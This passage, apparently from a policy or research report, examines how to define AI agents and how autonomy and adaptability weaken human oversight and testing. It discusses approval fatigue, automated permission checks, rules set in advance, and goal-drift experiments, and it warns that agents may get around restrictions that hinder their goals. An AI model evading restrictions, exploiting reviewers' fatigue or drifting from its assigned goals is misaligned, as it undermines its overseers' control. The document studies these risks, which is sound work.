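Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, use a similar list but add a fourth attribute, impact potential, the scale of the consequences an agent's actions could have. This fills a gap, because the other properties may show how hard a harm is to foresee but not how bad it would be. An agent that orders paper clips for the clinic could be just as autonomous, adaptable and complex as one that orders insulin.

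Chaffer and colleagues then sort agents into four risk tiers, from minimal to unacceptable, but they give no rule for turning the four attributes into a tier. They rate medical diagnosis as high-risk and customer service as moderate, and they put personal assistants in the lowest tier, treating them as routine systems that can do negligible harm. A personal assistant with access to its owner's bank account could score highly on all four attributes and still be placed in the lowest tier.

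### Choosing systems by how people use them

Almost any program has some autonomy and some complexity, so a researcher who studies these properties still has to decide which systems to look at. Under one operational definition, a system is an agent if someone has deployed it to make or carry out decisions in a real setting. The clinic's agent does both, since it chooses a supplier and then pays. An outsider could check this by looking at how the clinic orders its supplies, whereas to apply Bent's definition, they would have to find out what records the software keeps internally.

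In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) propose a narrower definition, which they call "realist". They define agentic AI as a way of delivering software, comparable to renting a program over the internet, in which an application carries out multi-step tasks within a business. They contrast this with a robot that explores the deep sea and collects unknown creatures. The robot would navigate alone and adapt to a complex environment, but it would not meet their definition because it is not part of a business process. It would meet the broader definition because it makes decisions in a real ocean.

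Benthall and Clark also reject the common practice of calling any group of cooperating language models a "multi-agent system". In their view, splitting a task between several models is often just a software design choice, like dividing a long program into subroutines. The split does not by itself give the system new goals or change who is responsible for it.

Benthall and Clark focus on business use because they think an agent's success depends on details that its model never encountered in training. A language model learns from general sources, not from a particular clinic's stock records, habits and staff. High scores on general tests therefore can't show that the agent will work there, so the clinic has to develop its own tests. They add that once an organisation has good tests, it can often replace the language model with something much simpler. The clinic might find that a short program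 does nearly everything it needs by reordering gloves from the cheapest of three approved suppliers whenever stock falls below ten boxes.

Under the realist definition, the clinic would still have agentic AI after the change, as long as the program carried out several connected steps. But the clinic's manager would find the new system much easier to predict. We can use deployment to identify systems worth examining, but Pan and colleagues' properties are meant to explain why some deployed systems surprise people more than others, which deployment cannot explain.

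### One model in three settings

At a trade fair, the software firm might connect the model behind the clinic's agent to an invented stock list and a pretend supplier. Later, the clinic might try the same model as an adviser that reads the real stock database and recommends purchases to a clerk, who places the orders. Finally, the clinic could give the model email and a payment card and let it order by itself.

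IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's guidance for organisations that deploy agents, separates an agent's "action-space" (the actions its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (the degree to which it can decide when and how to act). It also describes four levels of human involvement, ranging from a human directing and approving every step to the agent needing no approval, though somebody may check its actions afterwards.

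| | Demonstration | Advising a clerk | Placing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system can affect | Nothing outside the demonstration | The clerk's choice | The clinic's money and stock |
| Who places real orders | Nobody | The clerk | The system |
| Autonomy | High, but only within the demonstration | Low | High |
| Adaptability | Limited to situations the firm has prepared | Can recommend a new supplier | Can switch to a new supplier |
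| Complexity | Low | Moderate | Highest, with live emails and payments |
| Deployed to make or carry out real decisions? | No | Depends on the clerk | Yes |

The model is the same in all three columns, so the differences come from its tools, its surroundings and the people around it. A developer who tested only the model would miss most of these differences.

The middle column is the hardest to judge. If the clerk compares prices and sometimes rejects a recommendation, the clerk makes the decision and the system only informs it, but if the clerk copies every recommendation into the order form without reading it, the system has effectively decided what to buy. The clinic could move from the first case to the second over a few months without anyone changing the software or intending to delegate anything. Defining agents by deployment avoids asking what kind of thing the software is, but somebody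 still has to judge at what point it makes decisions.

Other definitions would classify some of these cases differently. Benthall and Clark would probably count the adviser, because they include systems that significantly augment employees as well as those that replace them. Shavit and colleagues' measure would change less between the second and third columns, because it concerns what a system could achieve with little supervision, and a clerk's supervision doesn't make the model less capable. New tools could still raise the model's score.

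The clinic could also choose an option between the last two columns. One of IMDA's intermediate levels requires human approval only at critical points, such as payments above a set amount. If the clinic set the limit at £200, the £270 glove order would need the manager's approval, but a £62 order for ten boxes from the usual supplier would not.

### Official definitions

Governments use some of the same words, but often to define AI in general. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven definitions and policy frameworks, most of them from public bodies, and finds that the EU's AI Act does not define agentic AI separately. Agents come under the Act's definition of an "AI system", which refers to "varying levels of autonomy" and to "adaptiveness". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, similarly describes AI systems that "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness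 after deployment".

These phrases cover a wide range of systems, including some with very little autonomy. The OECD's definition also covers systems that produce recommendations, so it would include both the clinic's adviser and the version that places orders. Distinguishing agents from other systems would require a further test.

"Adaptiveness" is also ambiguous. Osmond and Jego criticise official guidance, such as that of the Australian state of New South Wales, for describing agents as continuously learning. They point out that the model itself stays fixed and that an agent's apparent memory is only stored text. If regulators required a new assessment whenever a system "learned", the clinic might need one each time its agent recorded a delivery date, although a stored note can change the agent's next order.

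In its 2023 white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) targeted adaptable and autonomous systems because of the problems it expected these properties to cause. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI* (2023), adaptability referred to the difficulty of explaining how a system reached its results, since it relies on patterns its programmers may not have anticipated, and autonomy referred to the difficulty of assigning responsibility. The Law Gazette, a magazine for lawyers, approved of DSIT's decision not to seek a general definition of AI and to concentrate on systems whose results are hard to explain or may depart radically from what people intended.

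This is the closest of the official approaches to the argument about foresight, but explaining a result afterwards is different from foreseeing it. Someone reading the clinic's log might be able to explain every step of the glove order, although nobody could have described the order in advance. It may be hard to tell why a spam filter blocked a particular email, but everyone who installs one can foresee that it will sometimes block a genuine message.

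Singapore's framework deals specifically with agents. IMDA accepts that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but says that agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a goal that a user has set. It concentrates on agents built on language models but recognises that others follow fixed rules. IMDA published the framework in January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that an update in May added case studies and new advice on subjects such as systems with several agents.

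Raji and Bashir (2026) reviewed the academic literature in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* and found no other official framework devoted to agentic AI. They narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed papers. According to one of those papers, agentic AI still had no clear legal definition at the end of 2025.

Complexity is less prominent in these definitions than autonomy and adaptability. Neither the EU nor the British white paper uses it as a defining feature. IMDA does not require it either, but warns that results become less predictable as organisations deploy several agents that interact in complex ways.

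### Simple software, changing settings and missing units

A definition based on deployment includes software that few people would call an agent. Suppose the clinic uses a program that gives patients two points for each missed appointment and one for each late cancellation. It stops patients with five or more points from booking online, and no staff member reviews the decision. The program carries out real decisions, so it counts as an agent under this definition. Requiring agents to use a language model would exclude it, but would also exclude the rule-based agents that IMDA recognises.

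Pan and colleagues' properties can at least describe what is unusual about this program. It is autonomous in the sense that nobody approves its decisions, but it cannot adapt and is not at all complex. Anyone who knows the rule can work out that a patient with two missed appointments and one late cancellation has five points. Even so, the clinic might not realise that the rule would shut out patients with dementia, who may forget their appointments. Counting such programs as agents is useful for research, because they show how often people overlook harms even when a system is simple. It is less useful for lawmakers, who might accidentally apply rules for AI agents to much ordinary office software.

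Another objection is that moving a system from a trade fair to a clinic should not make it an agent. Some researchers accept that it can. In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) count a model's answer to a single question as agent behaviour when it forms part of an unfolding task, an interaction or a setting where it has consequences. Interface similarly argues that a system's risk depends on where people deploy it and how much control they keep, as well as on its capabilities. This seems right for questions about foresight, since the system would encounter patients with latex allergies in the clinic but not at the trade fair.

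Defining agents partly by their setting causes practical problems, though. The company that trains a model has to take precautions before it knows where customers will use the model. A system can also cause harm before anyone has deployed it. If an engineer at the trade fair forgot to disconnect a real payment card, the demonstration could buy real gloves. IMDA avoids this problem by describing a sandbox, a closed environment for running software, as one where tools cannot affect any other system. Checking what a system can affect, rather than what the firm meant to deploy, would catch the engineer's mistake.

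The properties also lack agreed units. Interface acknowledges that measuring autonomy realistically is an open research problem, because a good test would have to cover many tasks and reflect an agent's tools, the limits on its use and how people work with it. Chaffer and colleagues describe their attributes as measurable but provide no scale. Without one, people can tell which of two systems has more of a property when the difference is obvious, as in Shavit and colleagues' examples, but not how much more.

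Such comparisons rank one system above another overall only when it is at least as high on every property. The version of the clinic's agent that places orders ranks above the adviser because it is more autonomous, more complex and no less adaptable. When each system is higher on a different property, as with the clinic's agent and Anthropic's shop agent, the ranking depends on how much each property matters. This is a bigger problem for lawmakers than for researchers, who can still study the properties one at a time.

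### The case for a threshold

If a law required organisations to register their AI agents, a description of its software's autonomy would not be enough for the clinic to tell whether it had to register.

British law on self-driving vehicles is an example of how a threshold can work. According to Interface, once a vehicle can drive itself well enough, the law stops treating the person inside as the driver for purposes of liability. Passengers do not have to judge this themselves, because the authorities must approve a vehicle before anyone can use it on the road as self-driving. AI agents have no comparable approval system. When Interface published its brief in April 2025, no self-driving vehicles of this kind were yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence of how well the law worked.

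A threshold that is too high can do harm. Osmond and Jego argue that if regulators reserve the term "agentic AI" for systems at Level 4 or 5 of autonomy, they create a safe harbour from the rules for Level 3 systems, which Osmond and Jego describe as single models that plan and carry out several steps. These systems already have the tools and the repeating cycle of action that make agents risky.

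For example, guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines agentic AI as a system that coordinates several agents. A European Commission report takes a similar view. The clinic's agent would fit neither definition because it works alone, even though it can spend money and send patients' details to strangers. Osmond and Jego also object to thresholds based on how advanced a model is. An older model that can edit a live database may do serious damage, while a powerful one that only writes text cannot directly change anything.

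Companies may redesign their products to stay below a threshold, and whether this is bad depends on what they change. Interface welcomes the possibility. If the most autonomous agents faced stricter legal standards, developers might build agents that ask for approval before making payments. This would make the clinic safer, at least if its manager read the requests. If the threshold instead depended on the number of cooperating agents, a developer could avoid it by giving all the work to one agent, without making the clinic safer. A good threshold therefore depends on a feature that affects the risk, so that developers can avoid the rules only by making their systems less dangerous.

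Osmond and Jego think autonomy itself involves such a boundary. They call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a scale, because a model that produces one answer differs in structure from one that runs in a cycle, uses tools and acts on the results. This distinction is useful and easier to check than most degrees of autonomy. But it does not remove the need for degrees, because the clinic could run the same cycle with approval at every step, only for amounts above £200, or never. Osmond and Jego's proposed definition also refers to "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

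Lawmakers could use a simple test like this to decide which systems a rule covers, and the properties to decide how much care is reasonable. Courts could also examine the properties after an accident. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose that judges treat an AI system's observable operating characteristics as evidence, and map how people, organisations and software each contributed to the result, without making the system a legal person. This would help a court assess what happened at the clinic, but the clinic would be less certain beforehand about what the law required. IMDA can manage with a loose definition partly because its framework offers guidance. IMDA asks organisations to consider the range of an agent's actions, whether those actions are reversible and how autonomous the agent is, and lets them choose their precautions.

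## How does autonomy make harm harder to foresee or stop?

An autonomous system decides and acts without human direction or approval. Someone who directs a task in detail can look for mistakes in the plan before work starts, and someone who approves each action can stop a bad one before it takes effect. The clinic's manager can do neither, because she gave the purchasing agent only a goal and it pays without asking her.

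### Choosing the goal and choosing the means

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the freedom to choose a goal (goal autonomy) from the freedom to choose how to achieve it (solution autonomy). In its account, the human user chooses the goal and leaves the agent to choose how to achieve it, which is why the agent's actions can surprise people.

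Suppose the manager had instead told a clerk to order ten boxes from the usual supplier whenever stock fell below ten. She could check that plan before he followed it. She might notice that the usual supplier takes five days to deliver and tell him to order sooner, or add that the gloves must not contain latex. When she tells the agent to keep the clinic supplied at a reasonable price, she has no such plan to check, because the agent works out its plan after it starts. On Sunday, nobody could have read the part about the new supplier, because it depended on Monday's search results.

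The manager could ask the agent to write a plan before it buys anything. People seem to read plans more critically than single requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Many of the rejected plans may have been unsuitable rather than dangerous. A written plan covers only what the agent expects to happen. An agent that has to follow it exactly can't respond to a supplier who replies late, but if the agent can depart from the plan, the manager may have approved steps it never takes.

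Managers also let human employees decide how to do a task, and this usually works, but Reed and colleagues think agents are less predictable than staff. An agent imitates reasoning about causes and may mistake a correlation for a cause. Its tolerance for risk may differ from its user's in ways that are hard to see, and its explanation of a decision may not describe how it reached that decision. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that employees learn what matters from training, colleagues and conversation. A clerk who has worked at the clinic for a year knows which patients react to latex. A language model's training probably covered latex allergies in general, but the model has no information about those patients unless somebody provides it.

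A means to one goal can also become a goal itself. To the manager, finding a supplier that could deliver by Wednesday was a means of keeping the cupboard full, but for several steps it was the agent's goal. A person can therefore set the overall goal without choosing, or even imagining, the smaller ones. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may get around restrictions that hinder its goal, or put its user's aims ahead of other people's interests.

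### Two ways to grade autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model controls. Their scale has five levels, shown here with examples from the clinic:

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarising the stock list |
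| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program follows | Sorting emails into invoices and queries |
| Tool call | Which tool the program runs, and with what inputs | Searching for glove prices |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | The purchasing agent |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | An agent that writes its own program for dealing with a supplier |

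As autonomy increases, people can check less of what an agent will do in advance. A developer can read every path that a router might follow. With a multi-step agent, the developer can list the available tools but not the order the agent will use them in. An agent that writes its own code can also do things that the listed tools don't.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their autonomy grades from those for self-driving cars and base them on what the principal still has to do. The grades run from A.0, where the system can act only as the principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight or control. At A.2, the principal must be ready to take over at any moment. At A.3, the system does most of the work but needs human input for critical decisions, and at A.4, it works alone in certain circumstances.

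Mitchell and colleagues' scale mostly measures how far people have stopped directing a system, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mostly measures how far they have stopped approving its actions. The clinic's agent is at about A.4 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. If the clinic required approval for payments above £200, the agent would drop to about A.3, but it would still be a multi-step agent on Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the model would still choose the steps. A programming agent whose user approves every command is in the bottom row of the table because it writes and runs code, even though its user still has a great deal of control. Mitchell and colleagues might not call it fully autonomous, since elsewhere they reserve the term for systems that can run their own code "beyond predefined constraints".

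Neither scale shows how dangerous a system is. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) consider any single ordered scale of autonomy insufficient, partly because it leaves out context and differences in what systems do. Such scales can also be hard to use. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested a survey for programmers that used five levels based on the user's role. Participants struggled with these levels, so the researchers replaced them with a simple five-point scale.

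### How much agents do unsupervised

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some of the best figures on how long agents work alone. It measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by its user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic acknowledges that time is an imperfect measure, because a faster model can do more in the same time. The figures also come from only one product, used mainly for programming.

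Most agents in other settings probably work in short stretches too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Users give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they have changed how they supervise the agent rather than stopped supervising it. That seems plausible for programming, where a user can often undo a bad edit. It would be less reassuring at the clinic, where the agent might already have paid by the time the manager noticed a problem and could interrupt.

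Users may approve an agent's actions without checking them. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. In August 2026 the company began making an automated check the default. A separate program reviews each action, blocks those it classes as risky and sometimes refers one to the user, so most actions happen without a person seeing them first.

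Carelessness does not fully explain these figures. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who use agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing code can miss harmful actions, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code. Programmers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without looking closely. The survey relied on self-reports and did not aim for a representative sample, but it suggests that knowing about a danger may not make people check for it.

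### The arithmetic of unreviewed steps

A small chance of harm at each step can become a large one over a long task. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of being harmful, regardless of what happens at the others. The chance that a step is harmless is 0.999, so the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, the chance that a given step does harm falls to 0.02%, and the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps becomes

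1 − 0.9998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

| Number of steps | No review | Review catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% |

The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, but the pattern holds for any small chance. Someone who has watched an agent complete a few ten-step tasks has little evidence about how it will perform over 1,000 steps.

Real errors are often correlated. For example, an agent might misunderstand its goal in one of every 100 runs, with a tenth of its actions in that run being harmful and all its other runs harmless. The average is still one harmful action per 1,000 steps. However, only 1% of 1,000-step runs now contain any harmful action, and each of those contains about 100. The clinic could use such an agent for months and reasonably conclude that it was safe.

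One error can also cause others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes "contamination", in which an agent keeps a mistake and reuses it, and "cascade", in which one error influences several later events. If the clinic's agent records a carton of ten boxes as a single box, every later order is based on the wrong stock level. An error rate measured on short tasks would then underestimate the rate on long ones, and the true chance of harm could be higher than 63%.

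A reviewer's mistakes can also be correlated. A manager who has never considered that latex gloves could be a problem will approve the fiftieth order as readily as the first, so checking all 50 orders is no more likely to catch the problem than checking one.

Reviewers also get tired. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results while promoting the automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Still, if a reviewer caught 13.6% of harmful actions, the 63% in the example would fall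 only to 58%.

Fatigue matters even if the reviewer starts well. If a reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions in the first 100 steps but only 20% in the other 900, the chance that at least one gets through is about 52%. That is much closer to the chance with no review than to the 18% expected if the reviewer kept catching 80%.

The design of the requests makes this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that some users approve everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. The requests also tend to show a command but not its effect on the user's files. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they make such decisions. They advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may just be tired. An agent that stopped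 asking about glove orders because the manager had approved 20 in a row might be relying on approvals she gave without paying attention.

People cannot always stop a harmful action when they notice it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents. In 60 of them, nobody had a chance to intervene in time, and in 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand control to a person failed.

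### Checking each action or checking the pattern

Baum and colleagues argue that better reviewers would not solve the problem. Their example is an agent that sorts a research-group leader's messages, drafts her replies and accepts or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would still be making the decisions she wanted to hand over.

She could instead review the agent's work at the end of each week. But some harms become visible only as a pattern, after they have happened. Suppose the agent declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so most of the meetings it declines are with students. The leader would object to this because she cares about supervising them, but no single refusal would have alerted her. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished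 manuscript to six people, each time for a good reason, and so circulate confidential work far more widely than she would have allowed.

A late weekly check matters more when nobody can undo the damage. The clinic can return unopened gloves, but the leader can't recall a manuscript that people have read. Anthropic used Claude to classify actions that agents took through its service for software developers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, that figure treats each action separately. One declined meeting is easy to rearrange, but a student who has gone without supervision for a term can't get that time back.

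### Setting rules in advance

Baum and colleagues want people to do more of their supervising before the agent starts. The person in charge writes what they call a normative agenda, which typically has four kinds of content. For the clinic's agent, it might include:

- purposes, such as keeping the clinic stocked and treating a shortage as worse than a high price;
- limits on what the agent may do, such as spending no more than £500 a week and never putting patients' details in an email;
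- considerations to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as patients' safety mattering more than cost;
- conditions for escalation, when the agent must stop and ask, such as before an order above £200 or a purchase from a new supplier.

The escalation conditions restore human approval, but only for cases the manager has picked out. She also reads the agent's records regularly and revises the agenda when she finds something she had left out. The research-group leader, for example, would see what had happened to her students and give their meetings priority.

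Baum and colleagues say that something must also make the agent respond to the written agenda, whether its training, restrictions within its software or outside controls such as a spending limit at the bank. They base this on a theory of "meaningful human control", which arose in debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues explain the theory's two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature. Its behaviour must also be traceable to at least one person who designs or uses the system and properly understands it. The clinic's agent would meet the first condition better if its orders changed when the clinic took on a patient with a latex allergy.

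The manager has to write the rules before she knows what will go wrong. If she never thinks of latex, she won't forbid it. A broader rule could still help, such as requiring the agent to ask before buying any product the clinic hasn't used before. It would then ask about the new gloves, and she might check what they were made of. To write this rule, she only needs to know that unfamiliar products can cause trouble, even if she can't foresee how.

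Baum and colleagues accept that their approach could give only an illusion of control. A clinic could produce an impressive agenda, hold regular reviews and file the records without changing anything the agent did. They argue that the approach still makes empty supervision easier to recognise, because a genuine agenda gives reasons as well as boxes to tick, and a genuine inspection compares long stretches of the agent's behaviour with those reasons. Under their approach, the person in charge must also answer for any harm within her role, even if she completed every form and was not at fault. They think organisations should put off using a high-risk system if nobody can supervise it properly.

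This is a reasonable answer to someone investigating afterwards, but it offers less protection to a manager who sincerely believes she is in control. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people with no software background to test rules set in advance. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action, a second decided only about actions that a model had flagged, and the third set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things.

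The people who set rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. Of their 140 rules, 114 deferred the decision by having the agent ask first, and participants approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. The 16 "never" rules stopped 31 unrequested actions without anyone having to pay attention. Participants reported feeling highly in control under all three arrangements, so that feeling was a poor guide to how well they were protected.

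Yan's participants set their rules once, while Baum and colleagues expect people to inspect the results and revise their rules. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-setting group alone, so assignment to groups was not fully random. Even so, the results suggest that escalation can have the same weakness it is meant to fix, because it passes the decision back to a person who may just say yes. The clinic's spending limit and its ban on emailing patients' details would be more dependable than a long list of situations that require asking the manager.

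### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous AI agents. They collected descriptions of agents from research, news and product marketing, and considered how greater autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They accept that more autonomous agents could be more helpful and save people time. But they conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control, and they find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify those risks.

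Mitchell and colleagues object in particular to the top level, where an agent writes and runs its own code, partly for security reasons. At the first four levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can block communication with outsiders, for example. At the top level, the agent could create a breach its developers had not foreseen. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that actions which seem safe separately could combine to cause harm, and that an agent could create processes outside the guardrails people had set. They recall a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

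Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also consider full autonomy undesirable, except in a system whose effects are wholly contained, whose capabilities are significantly limited and whose behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want.

Mitchell and colleagues' analysis is qualitative, so it does not show how fast the risks grow from one level to the next. The people in their missile example were also well placed to judge, because they had a second source of information and a strong reason to use it. Someone approving an agent's hundredth request of the day may have neither.

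Supporters of full autonomy say it could help people understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. The argument about human error is stronger, and there is now some evidence for it. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose between the two modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier tasks.

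People can also override a correct warning. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but the people it assisted still approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required, so the people corrected some of the model's mistakes but also made their own.

People are more useful when they contribute something the agent lacks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that people could steer outperformed fully autonomous ones. According to Anthropic, people most often interrupted Claude Code to correct it or supply missing technical information. The manager may be bad at noticing a wrong payment among 50 requests but very good at telling the agent about a patient's allergy.

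The evidence therefore counts more against requiring people to approve every action than against human control in general. People still have some control over an agent with an automated check, since they decide what the check should block and can override many of its decisions. Mitchell and colleagues ask only that humans keep some level of control. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

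Keeping people capable of that kind of review may be difficult. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents erodes the skills that supervision requires. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails, which she called an "irony of automation". They also fear that training agents on users' approvals will teach the agents to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept. They argue that better-aligned agents could make human supervision unnecessary, as some people expect, only with advances that nobody has yet demonstrated.

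Their remedies include giving reviewers regular breaks, planting errors to see whether they notice, and having people do the work themselves from time to time. A manager who has not bought gloves for two years may no longer know what a box should cost, and placing an occasional order herself would help her recognise a bad order.

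## How does adaptability weaken what testing shows?

A clinic that can't rely on people to catch bad orders one at a time may want its purchasing agent tested thoroughly before using it. The software firm could run the agent through thousands of trial orders and count the harmful ones. That count measures how the agent behaved during the trials, in the situations it met there. An agent that adapts may behave differently in new situations, or may have changed since the test.

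### Four kinds of adaptability

The word "adaptability" covers at least four things:

| Kind | Example at the clinic | How long the change lasts | Do current agents have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning within a task | The usual supplier is too slow, so the agent looks for another | Until the task ends | Nearly all do, because they act in a cycle |
| Behaviour shaped by context | The agent picks cheaper gloves after reading a long email thread about saving money | While the text stays in the model's input | All those built on language models do |
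| Stored memory | The agent notes that a new supplier was reliable and tries it first next month | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | Many do, depending on the product |
| Retraining or updates | The AI company replaces the language model | Until the next version | Developers often update models, but agents that retrain themselves are mostly research systems |

Working on a long task is different from having persistent memory. *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that an agent may pursue one goal for days and then stop, whereas an agent with persistent memory carries information into later tasks. Notes that such an agent saved last month can therefore affect an order that takes only two minutes.

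All of these differ from randomness, which can make an agent act differently on identical input. Suppose the firm runs one glove order 100 times with the same memory, and the agent chooses the new supplier in 30 runs. The variation among those runs is random. If the firm repeats the test after the agent has taken notes for a month, and the agent now chooses the new supplier in 80 runs, it has almost certainly adapted. Testers can deal with randomness by running more trials, but more trials of last month's agent would not show how its new notes have changed its behavior.

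### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the firm runs 3,000 trial orders and none is harmful. If the true rate of harmful orders were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

An agent that harmed one order in 1,000 would pass this test only about 5% of the time, so the firm can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of trials is a quick way to get the same answer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of limit.

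If clinics together place 100,000 orders with the agent, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 100 harmful ones. The test can't rule out that many, though it doesn't show that they will occur. To lower the limit to about ten, the firm would need 30,000 trials without a harmful order. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to show that models with similar scores on ordinary tests can differ greatly in how many failures they cause at scale.

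Kaur defends testing against critics who consider it almost worthless. If an agent causes harm in 1% of cases, it has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials by luck. Rare harms are much harder to test for. Finding no harm on 520 prompts, the size of one well-known benchmark, hardly helps to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, because that result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

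All these calculations assume that real orders resemble the trials, that the agent has not changed, and that the trials are roughly independent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero failure rates and found that one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Similarly, 3,000 attempts to buy the same gloves would reveal little about how the clinic's agent buys insulin.

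### When real situations differ from the trials

Replanning makes it harder to design trials that resemble real orders. In a trial, a pretend supplier might answer every email within a minute. If a real supplier takes a day, the agent may look for another, which it never had reason to do in the trials. An agent's choices also affect which situations it meets next, so a small difference between the trials and real life can grow during a task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that tests that start from prepared situations can mislead when agents reach different situations in use.

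Context causes a similar problem, because a test usually starts with a short, tidy input, while a working agent may be acting on a long history. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers gave agents a goal in a simulated stock market and pressured them to pursue a competing one. Every agent they tested drifted somewhat from its original goal.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. They told each model to maximise a fund's profits, then sent it messages urging it to invest in low-emission companies instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to its original goal. From this result alone, a tester might have concluded that developers had solved goal drift.

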